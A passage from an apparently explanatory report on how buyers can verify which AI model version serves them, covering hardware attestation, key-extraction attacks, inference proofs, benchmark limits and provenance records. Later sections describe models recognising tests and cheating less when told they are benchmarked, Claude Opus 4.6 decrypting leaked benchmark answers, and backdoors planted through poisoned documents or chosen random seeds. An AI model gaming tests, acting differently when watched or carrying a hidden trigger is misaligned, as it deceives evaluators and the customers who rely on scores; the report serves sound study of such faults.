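For a public model, anyone can download the same release, run Modelwrap and compare roots. If Tern's weights are private, the bank can see whether the root has changed but can't tell which model it was calculated from. An auditor with access to the weights would have to calculate the root and sign a statement linking it to Tern 2.4. As with Sentry's hashes, the root won't match the manifest hash in Larkfield's transition record, so Larkfield should publish both.

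### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's phone or computer. *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public transparency log. Apple promised to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. So for some weeks, a phone may send data to software that outsiders can't yet inspect.

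Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check that the log is consistent, download the files for each release, and run a release on a Mac, though only with demonstration models. Apple applies the same integrity protection to models as to code, which should stop an intruder from swapping the weights on a server, but outsiders can't compare the production weights with a published copy.

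Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, when they tested the PCC model between December 2025 and early March 2026. A new Apple model was announced in January, so they needed to know whether the one they were testing had changed. Despite PCC's cryptography, they had to identify the model much as customers of an ordinary API would, by repeating some earlier prompts. They got the same answers.

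They also found a difference between Apple's published source code and its running servers. Each device sends a credential showing that it may use PCC, and the published code checks the credential's signature. When the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, PCC still answered, so the check was apparently switched off. Such differences are hard to find by reading the source code, because outsiders can't compile it into exactly the software that Apple runs.

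A server's settings may explain some of them. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an updated table of contents for Apple's PCC security guide. One entry describes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that affect how a server behaves after it has started. Anyone relying on PCC's attestation should find out which settings and files it covers.

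In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. Apple still approves all the PCC software, and its devices reject anything else. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add that the two companies built open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can inspect that layer too. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the service was still in preview and that Apple was continuing to run its own servers.

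### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar service for its own Gemini models. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic. The user's device checks the first server it reaches. That server connects only to other servers that have passed Google's checks, including those that run the model on Google's own AI chips.

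Google does much of the checking internally. A service compares each machine with Google's reference values and gives it a secret key if it passes. The user's device accepts servers that can prove they hold such a key. With PCC, the device itself compares the server's measurement with the public log. Google said in November 2025 that later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until then, people had the ledger and an external auditor's review of the design.

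Google's ledger covers programs, and Google's description of the service doesn't mention a hash of Gemini's weights. An outsider can therefore check some of the software but not which version of Gemini is running.

### Smaller services with open-weight models

Open-weight models are easier to check in principle, but the services that attest them vary greatly in quality. *Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that tests several of these services daily. A copy from May 2026 has 22 entries from four providers, and only one entry passed every required check. Half of the entries returned no evidence, often because the server timed out or the model was missing. These included all six of Tinfoil's entries, although a separate manual audit of Tinfoil was favourable.

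The registry's own checks rely on a program that reads reports from NVIDIA's and Intel's verification services without checking the signatures, so someone could forge a report.

None of the registry's automated checks compares the weights with a published hash. Most concern the hardware, the encryption key and a file that lists the programs to run. A service can pass all of them and still answer with the wrong model. On 5 May 2026, a program called hermes-agent requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from the provider NEAR AI, and the service silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The program detected this because it also compared the model name in the evidence with the one requested. A root like Tinfoil's would reveal a substitution even if the host had labelled the wrong model with the requested name.

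### What an update looks like to the client

When Larkfield changes anything the measurement covers, the client sees a new value. Suppose the bank accepts one version of the server software and one root for Tern's weights. If Larkfield fixes a bug in the server, the measurement changes but the root does not. If it fine-tunes Tern, both change, because the root is part of the startup settings, which the measurement covers. The bank needs the published settings to tell these cases apart.

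The attestation report doesn't show changes to anything outside the measurement. For example, if the server downloads its system prompt after starting, Larkfield can rewrite the prompt without changing the report.

The client's policy determines what happens next. An Apple device accepts any release that Apple has approved and logged, so users notice nothing. This works well for urgent security fixes, but it leaves the decision about each update to Apple. The version of hermes-agent in the registry is much stricter. It stores the exact hashes expected for each model, including those of the operating system and the deployment file, and refuses to connect if any of them changes. It connects again only after someone reviews the new values and adds them to the program.

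NEAR AI makes that review easier by recording changes to its deployment hashes on a public blockchain. A customer with a strict policy still needs a reviewer available, because the provider may switch off the old version before the customer has approved the new one.

### What accepted software can still do

A valid report identifies the software, but someone still has to examine what that software does. In the May registry, some models from the provider RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system, which included a script that let the operator install a key and log in as administrator. The measurement included the script, so the hardware's report was correct even though the operator could read customers' data.

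Apple uses PCC to process photographs whose origin it certifies. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked whether attestation could show that the servers don't also learn from the photographs. They built two small servers on their own machine. Both resized a photograph and returned it, but one also ran a training step and saved part of the gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a model's weights.

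For a single picture, that part of the gradient is enough to recover the input. In the first layer of a simple network, each neuron has a gradient for its bias (a constant it adds) and one for each of its weights. The weight gradients equal the bias gradient multiplied by the input. If the input is (0.2, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 3, the weight gradients are (0.6, 1.5), and dividing them by 3 recovers the input.

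The client accepted both servers for all 27 test photographs and received identical files from them. Husain and Nguyen used about 48 KB of saved data per photograph to reconstruct a 64 × 64 pixel version almost perfectly. When they removed the second server's measurement from the log, the client rejected that server, so the client's checks were working.

In the experiment, the log also contained the second server's measurement, and an expert who inspected that server's program might have found the extra step. The experiment shows that a client that accepts every logged release depends on someone having done that inspection. Husain and Nguyen recommend removing permanent storage and outgoing connections from such servers unless they are necessary, because a reviewer can check those restrictions more easily than every use of the data. The experiment did not use Apple's servers and gives no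 evidence that Apple trains on these photographs.

The same limit applies to updates. If Larkfield's measured software includes a rule that sends some requests to a cheaper model, the attestation will still be valid, and the bank will learn about the rule only if someone reads the code.

### TEE.fail and stolen attestation keys

All of this evidence depends on a signing key inside the processor. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that can extract such keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that some of the extracted keys came from fully updated machines with trusted status. The attack worked on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current technologies for running an entire server system in a TEE.

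Someone with a stolen key can sign a report about software that isn't running. The researchers used extracted keys to run AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation for protected GPUs. A dishonest host could similarly report the root of the promised model's weights while running another model.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and, according to Schneier on Security, control of its operating system kernel. Both are hard for a remote criminal to get, but a company that owns the servers already has them. Schneier gives little weight to the defence that the attack needs physical access, because TEEs are supposed to protect data from the machine's operator.

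SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories in response. Both companies treat such physical attacks as outside what the technology is meant to prevent, so customers shouldn't expect a software update to solve the problem. For now, the strength of attestation depends largely on who owns the machines. If Larkfield rents servers from a large cloud company, it would need that company's help, or a break-in at the data centre, to steal a key. If it runs Tern on its own servers, attestation gives a buyer much weaker protection against cheating by Larkfield itself.

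Apple had planned for physical attacks before TEE.fail. It takes high-resolution photographs of its servers' components, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. It also commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares servers for PCC. Requests don't reveal who sent them, so an attacker who compromised one server couldn't target a particular user's data.

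PCC at Google uses Intel TDX, one of the technologies that TEE.fail broke. For this deployment, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of approved hardware. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation rooted in chips from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen Intel key should not be enough to pass this check. Users still have to trust the chip makers and Apple, which approves the software and controls the hardware checks.

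### Proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment *c* to the weights. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, it then proves that it knows weights *W* such that *c* is the commitment to *W* and the model with weights *W* produces *y* from *x*. The customer learns nothing else about *W*.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) describes the leading recent system, also called DeepProve, which covers every token of an answer. The provider runs the model normally and then proves that the finished sequence is correct, which takes less work than proving each generation step.

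Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition, so much of the proof involves showing that very long sums are correct. DeepProve does this with a method called sum-check. For example, let g(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + *b* + 3*ab*, and suppose the provider claims that adding g over all four combinations of 0 and 1 gives 9.

1. The provider sends the formula 7*t* + 1, which it says is g(*t*, 0) + g(*t*, 1). The customer tries *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
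2. The customer picks a random number, say 5. The formula gives 36, so g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) should be 36.
3. The provider sends 16*t* + 10, which it says is g(5, *t*). The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
4. The customer picks another random number, say 4. The formula gives 74, and the customer calculates g(5, 4) directly and gets 74 too.

If the true total were not 9, the provider would have to send a false formula somewhere. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so checking the formula at a random number from a very large range will almost certainly expose it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. For operations that aren't sums or products, DeepProve also uses lookup arguments, which prove that pairs of inputs and outputs appear in an agreed table.

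Gailly and colleagues tested DeepProve on GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The smallest Gemma 3 has 270 million parameters, about twice as many as the smallest GPT-2. Both are much smaller than Kimi K3.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens proved per minute | 174 | 86 |
| Time per token | 0.34 seconds | 0.70 seconds |
| Time for a 300-token answer | 1.7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve proved 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer takes about 10 seconds. Assuming one proving machine costs $2 an hour, proofs for Gemma 3 would cost about $390 per million tokens.

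DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems, which suggests that they ran at only about one to nine tokens a minute. According to Gailly and colleagues, zkGPT (2025) is a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM (2024) focuses on individual parts of the calculation. Several of DeepProve's developers work for Lagrange Labs, so these comparisons come from a competitor.

A provider could lower the cost by proving only a sample of its answers. It would have to sign every answer before the customer chooses which ones it must prove. As with replays of training steps, this would catch widespread cheating but could miss an isolated substitution. Nobody has shown that this would be affordable for the largest models.

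A proof of inference also doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, who needs it to run the model. The proof concerns the weights behind *c*, so the customer still needs a record linking *c* to the version an auditor examined.

### Signed receipts for individual answers

An attestation report helps the bank when it connects to Tern, but months later the bank may need to show a court which model wrote a particular answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a receipt format for this purpose. After each answer, software in the TEE signs a receipt containing the model's name, version and hash; hashes of the request and the response; the time; and the hash of the attestation report. The client can add its own random number to prevent reuse of an old receipt.

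The bank would check the signature and recompute the hashes from its own copies of the complaint and the answer. It would also need the original attestation report, because the receipt contains only the report's hash. The bank should save the receipt and the report, along with the material needed to check the processor's signature.

According to the draft, a receipt doesn't prove that the response came from the model, or that the server loaded the weights whose hash the receipt contains. Both depend on the software that signed the receipt. The hardware report usually dates from when the server started, so it doesn't show that the TEE produced the response at the stated time. The format also covers only the main processor, not the GPU, which does most of the computation for a large language model. A provider may issue receipts from a machine with a protected GPU, but must not present them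 as evidence that the GPU's protection was on.

AIR is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 6 January 2027 unless its author renews it. Its intended status is "Informational", so it wouldn't become an IETF standard even if the IETF published it with that status. Sharif's draft, which also covers individual answers, has already expired. A customer who wants receipts now will have to agree on the format with the provider.

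The four kinds of evidence differ most in whom the customer has to trust:

| Evidence | Whom the customer must trust | Cost | What stays hidden | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested software, as in PCC and Private AI Compute | The chip makers, whoever has physical access, and the people who review the software; with Google, its internal checks too | Special servers and restricted access for the provider's own engineers | Prompts from the operator; weights from everyone outside | Which approved software received the request |
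| Attested software and weights, as at Tinfoil | The chip makers, whoever has physical access, and the reviewers | 0.8% more storage and up to about 80% longer loading | Prompts from the operator; the weights, if they are private | Which software received the request, and which weights it could load |
| AIR receipt | The same parties as for attested software, and the program that writes the receipt | A few hashes and one signature per answer | The text of the request and answer, which appear only as hashes | That the holder of the TEE's key linked this request, answer and model hash |
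| DeepProve's proof of inference | The mathematics and the proof-checking program | 0.34 to 0.70 seconds of proving per token for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | The weights, but not the prompt from the provider | That the committed model produced this answer |

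## What benchmark scores and provenance records each miss

Even a proof that Tern 2.4 wrote a particular answer does not show whether the answer was good. Someone has to run a model to find out how it behaves. Most buyers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Benchmarks have advantages over records. A buyer with only API access can run one, and the result concerns the behaviour the buyer is paying for. Tests can also reveal a regression that nobody would have predicted from a description of the update, such as the one that followed Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short.

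Tests can also use real conversations instead of a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, on a model the company is considering for release, to find new kinds of misbehaviour that a standard test wouldn't cover. Only the provider has everyone's conversations, but a customer such as the bank could replay its own past complaints.

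### What 500 clean answers establish

Suppose the bank picks 500 past complaints at random, sends them to Tern 2.4 and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same limit. If the bank handles 20,000 complaints a month, up to about 120 of them could still get a bad answer.

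Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If one prompt in a million triggers a fault, the chance that 500 random prompts include such a prompt is 1 − 0.999999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.05%.

| Random prompts without a failure | Failure rate is probably below (95% confidence) | Chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 63% |
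| 3 million | 0.0001% | 95% |

A fault that affects one prompt in a million can still matter. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent only one prompt a week, it would have appeared about 500 times a week. An attacker who knows what triggers the fault can also cause it every time, so the failure rate on random prompts does not measure the risk from attacks.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will get in use. Benchmark questions rarely are, so a model with a low failure rate on them may fail more often on prompts from a bank's customers.

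Chance also affects comparisons between versions. Larkfield's release rule allows no test score to fall by more than 1 point. Suppose that on a 500-question test, Tern 2.4 gets 10 questions wrong that Tern 2.3 got right, and 5 right that Tern 2.3 got wrong. Its score falls by exactly 1 point. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to Tern 2.4 would occur about 15% of the time, as often as 15 tosses of a fair coin give 10 or more heads. Larkfield would need a longer test to distinguish a real one-point drop from luck.

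*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that how the answers were scored affected the results more than the choice of prompts. Models in the middle of the ranking also changed places. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) found that a defect in the scoring program behind a safety leaderboard for models that control robots gave higher risk scores to models that completed more of their tasks. This could steer buyers towards less capable models. The paper recommends recording the scoring program's version and keeping logs detailed enough to rescore old runs. Without such records, a buyer can't tell whether a change in score came from the model or the scoring.

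### Leaked test questions

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose Tern 2.4 has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right. Its score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If Tern 2.3 was trained before the answers leaked and scored 60%, the update appears to have improved the model by 8 points, although Tern is no better at anything else.

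Answers can also reach a model during the test. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and pages on GitHub, where a model with a search tool can find them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

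With a better detection program, Anthropic found 11 more suspect solutions in a test that used several copies of the model together. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 solutions were still correct. The score fell slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A training record could expose the first kind of leak. If Larkfield used a system like Training Witnesses, the benchmark's owner could search the record for the exact questions, though not for paraphrases. Leaks during a test don't appear in the training record, so somebody has to read the logs of what the model searched for and opened to find them.

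### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

A benchmark score can be genuine but belong to a different model from the one on offer. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The announcement credited that score to "an experimental chat version" rather than the released model.

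After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the version on the leaderboard gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

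heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised entries, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But nothing told readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

This is the easiest fault to detect with provenance records. If LMArena had listed a hash of the tested weights, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have hashed the files and found the mismatch.

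### Models that recognise tests

Even when the tested weights match the released ones, a model may behave differently in a test than in normal use. Many models can now tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

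According to the Singapore laboratory Neo Research, Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu went from almost never recognizing safety tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

But a model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily act on that ability, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when the researchers added such reasoning. This is good evidence that the reasoning affects behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found a similar pattern without intervening. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of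 the runs in which it appeared to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the runs that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. A wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one, so some models may fail because they misidentify what a test is for.

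Anthropic's recent models show why this matters for updates. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The company also examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released later that year, in a set of audit transcripts. In 43% of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

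An outsider has tried to measure this for Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a programming task with an obvious way to cheat and compared how often they cheated with and without an opening line that said the task was part of a benchmark.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
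| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update cut cheating by 46 percentage points in tests with the line, but by only 23 points in tests without it. The work took only a couple of days and the researcher calls it very tentative, but it illustrates how an update can improve a score partly by making the model better at recognising tests.

Provenance records are little help in determining whether a model can recognize a test. An auditor with access to the training data might find that a developer had trained the model on tasks resembling a particular test. But a model could also learn what tests look like from ordinary text about AI research, and no entry in the record would stand out.

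### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Sometimes a test detects a real change but people misread what changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. In the first version of their study, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

However, every number in that test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime", without being able to tell whether a number was prime in either case. They argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour and not a loss of ability.

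Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime. Accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% to 51%, which Cesarano and Monperrus cite as an example of an undocumented change. When half the numbers are prime, a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, so the June version was close to useless for this task. But part of the drop occurred because the model had become less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step, so a customer with a different prompt might have seen a much smaller drop.

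Customers could have learned from a version transition record that the June version had new weights, but not that they should check its answers about prime numbers. Without a test, nobody would have known that those answers had changed.

### Poisoned training documents

A model can also be unsafe when everything in its records is true. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

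The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, about 600 times less than that.

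The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where the team taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An update might therefore remove a backdoor, or only make it less reliable, without anybody knowing it was there. Nobody has run the full experiment on models anywhere near the size of the leading ones, and producing gibberish is a fairly mild harm.

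Ordinary tests will probably miss such a backdoor, because the prompts won't contain the trigger. The records may look fine too, because if the developer collected the poisoned documents from the web in good faith, the dataset's hash is correct and a replay of the training gives the recorded result. Inspecting a random sample doesn't help much. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a sample of 10,000 documents from the 13-billion-parameter model's training data has only a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one.

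The records become useful once somebody has identified the documents. The developer, or an auditor with access to the data, can search for them and use the transition records to find every later version. Customers can learn the result only if the developer or auditor publishes it, or if the record lets outsiders search it. Records would also show if an attacker had tampered with the dataset after the developer hashed it.

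### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a much stronger sense. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

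Their first construction uses digital signatures. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the application contain a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. Only the attacker has the private key needed to sign. As long as nobody can forge the signature, the bank can't feasibly find an application on which the two classifiers differ, however many it submits. This works for any classifier, but the proof assumes the bank can't look inside the model.

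A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training starts from. Even if the company reveals these numbers, they look random to any efficient test, as long as a certain mathematical problem about lattices is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a simple learning method called random Fourier features, and a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, but neither proof covers large language models.

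In the second case, a normal training record would be accurate in every detail. An auditor who replayed the whole run from the recorded random numbers would get the recorded weights. Committing to a seed before training, as in proof-of-training-data, doesn't solve the problem, because the trainer can choose a bad seed and then commit to it.

The record would have to show that the trainer didn't control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, the trainer could prove it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. An auditor who takes part from the start can rule out this attack, but a customer who receives the finished model can't unless the record includes proof from such an auditor. Even these remedies depend on the two sides having agreed on the training algorithm.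 If the trainer also designs the algorithm, it has more places to hide a backdoor.

The proof also limits structural certificates, the other main kind of evidence. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers that small changes to the input can't fool. An attacker who could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method could produce a classifier that is vulnerable on every input. No efficient program could certify the robust classifiers and reject the vulnerable one, because by definition no efficient program can tell them apart. Buyers who want robustness certificates therefore need models whose training method rules out such backdoors.

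### Traits hidden in number sequences

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats.
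2. They had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal, although the word appeared nowhere in its training data. In one version of the experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning.

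The effect is fragile, however. The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which produces adapters made of two thin matrices. An adapter's rank, the number of columns in the first matrix, limits how complex the change can be. Transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When they removed the standard Qwen prompt the student had seen in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%.

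Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their conclusion is more reassuring for developers who retrain every weight than for buyers of adapters. The original results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also remain partly unexplained, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

### Is a model's origin worth examining?

Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations may need to look at where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. Subliminal learning supports this argument because a filter can't remove a trait that isn't visible in any single example, and a tester who doesn't suspect the trait may never ask about it. They saw the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, so a record that identifies both would help a buyer see where to look.

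One objection is that very few people could interpret such a record. A customer who reads that another model wrote part of Tern's training data learns almost nothing from it. In the newer results, transfer with the same teacher and the same kind of data could be strong, weak or absent, depending on the adapter's rank and the system prompt, so even an expert could not have predicted the outcome from the record.

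The objection is persuasive about predictions, but origin records can be useful even when nobody makes one. If somebody finds a fault in the teacher, they can use the records to find which models learned from it and need testing. That kind of link was missing for LAION-5B. The records therefore mainly help auditors and people who handle recalls. Ordinary customers benefit through them, and only if the developer recorded the teacher's identity.

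### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. NIST cited the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. The same reasoning would count against certifying a model once and trusting the result indefinitely.

The proof, by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). It adapts an argument related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concerns a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts and a checker that confirms proofs about them:

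1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm a proof of this statement for some prompt.
3. A program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a confirmed one, and output the prompt in question.
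4. That program needs some fixed code and the number n, which takes up very little space. If n is a million, it takes 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no such program can output.

The contradiction means that the checker can never confirm such a statement. But the statement concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining that. So Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow. The theorem applies just as well to a chatbot that refuses every prompt, which nobody can jailbreak. A second theorem, for prompts of limited length, has the same gap because it uses the same statement.

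It may well be impossible to secure a useful chatbot completely, though the evidence for this is empirical. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, and notes that nobody could try every prompt a modern model can accept. Attackers also keep inventing new methods after a test, so a certificate that a model withstood all known attacks in March may be out of date by June, even if the model hasn't changed. New attacks don't affect a valid signature or a proof of monotonicity, since neither is a claim about resisting attacks.

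NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails to block them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. A provider that follows this advice will change its served configuration more often, so its customers will have more updates to track.

### Faults and the evidence that can expose them

| Fault | Benchmark scores | Provenance records | Structural certificate |
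|---|---|---|---|
| Common regression after an update | Likely to reveal it, if the test covers the task | Anyone who can read them sees that something changed, but not the effect | Reveals it only if it breaks the certified property |
| Failure on one random prompt in a million | Almost certain to miss it | No sign of it | Can rule it out for the inputs that the proof covers |
| Test questions in the training data | Too high | An auditor, or the test's owner if the record is searchable, can find exact copies | Not affected |
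| Score earned by a different variant | Looks valid | Anyone with the weights can compare hashes, if the score came with one | Its model hash exposes a swap of the certified model |
| Different behaviour in tests | Too high or too low | An auditor might find training tasks that resemble the test | Applies in tests and in use alike |
| Backdoor from poisoned documents | Miss it unless a prompt contains the trigger | The developer or an auditor can find the documents once somebody has identified them | Feasible only for small models and precisely defined outputs |
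| Undetectable backdoor | Miss it | Can rule out tampered random numbers, if an auditor took part from the start | Impossible in general for the affected training methods |
| Trait passed on through generated data | Reveal it only if somebody tests for it | An auditor can see which model wrote the data | None, unless the trait has a formal definition |
| New jailbreak | Miss it, though adversarial tests may find it | No sign of it | Can rule out only actions with precise rules, such as refunds |

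## Tying test results to one model version

Record 7 in Tern's update history contains the hash 77a2…, which stops Larkfield from rewriting its test report for Tern 2.4. But the bank has only Larkfield's word that it ran those tests on the files with the manifest hash 5d1b…, rather than on a larger model or an earlier candidate. Most published scores come with a model's name but no hash. The bank needs a result that identifies the tested version and evidence that the same version is now answering its customers.

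Tying a test result to one model version is easy when the weights are open. An auditor downloads the model, runs the test, and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. Anyone can hash the same files and rerun the test.

When a model's weights are private, either the auditor or the provider has to take a risk. If the auditor sends its questions through the API, the provider sees them and could train on them, and the auditor can't tell which weights answered. If the provider hands over the weights, it could lose control of them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

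### Running the audit inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into. Their protocol has three stages:

1. If the model is too big for the audit, the provider first sends an encrypted copy to a TEE, which quantizes it and hashes both versions. The hardware signs a statement that the small version came from the large one.
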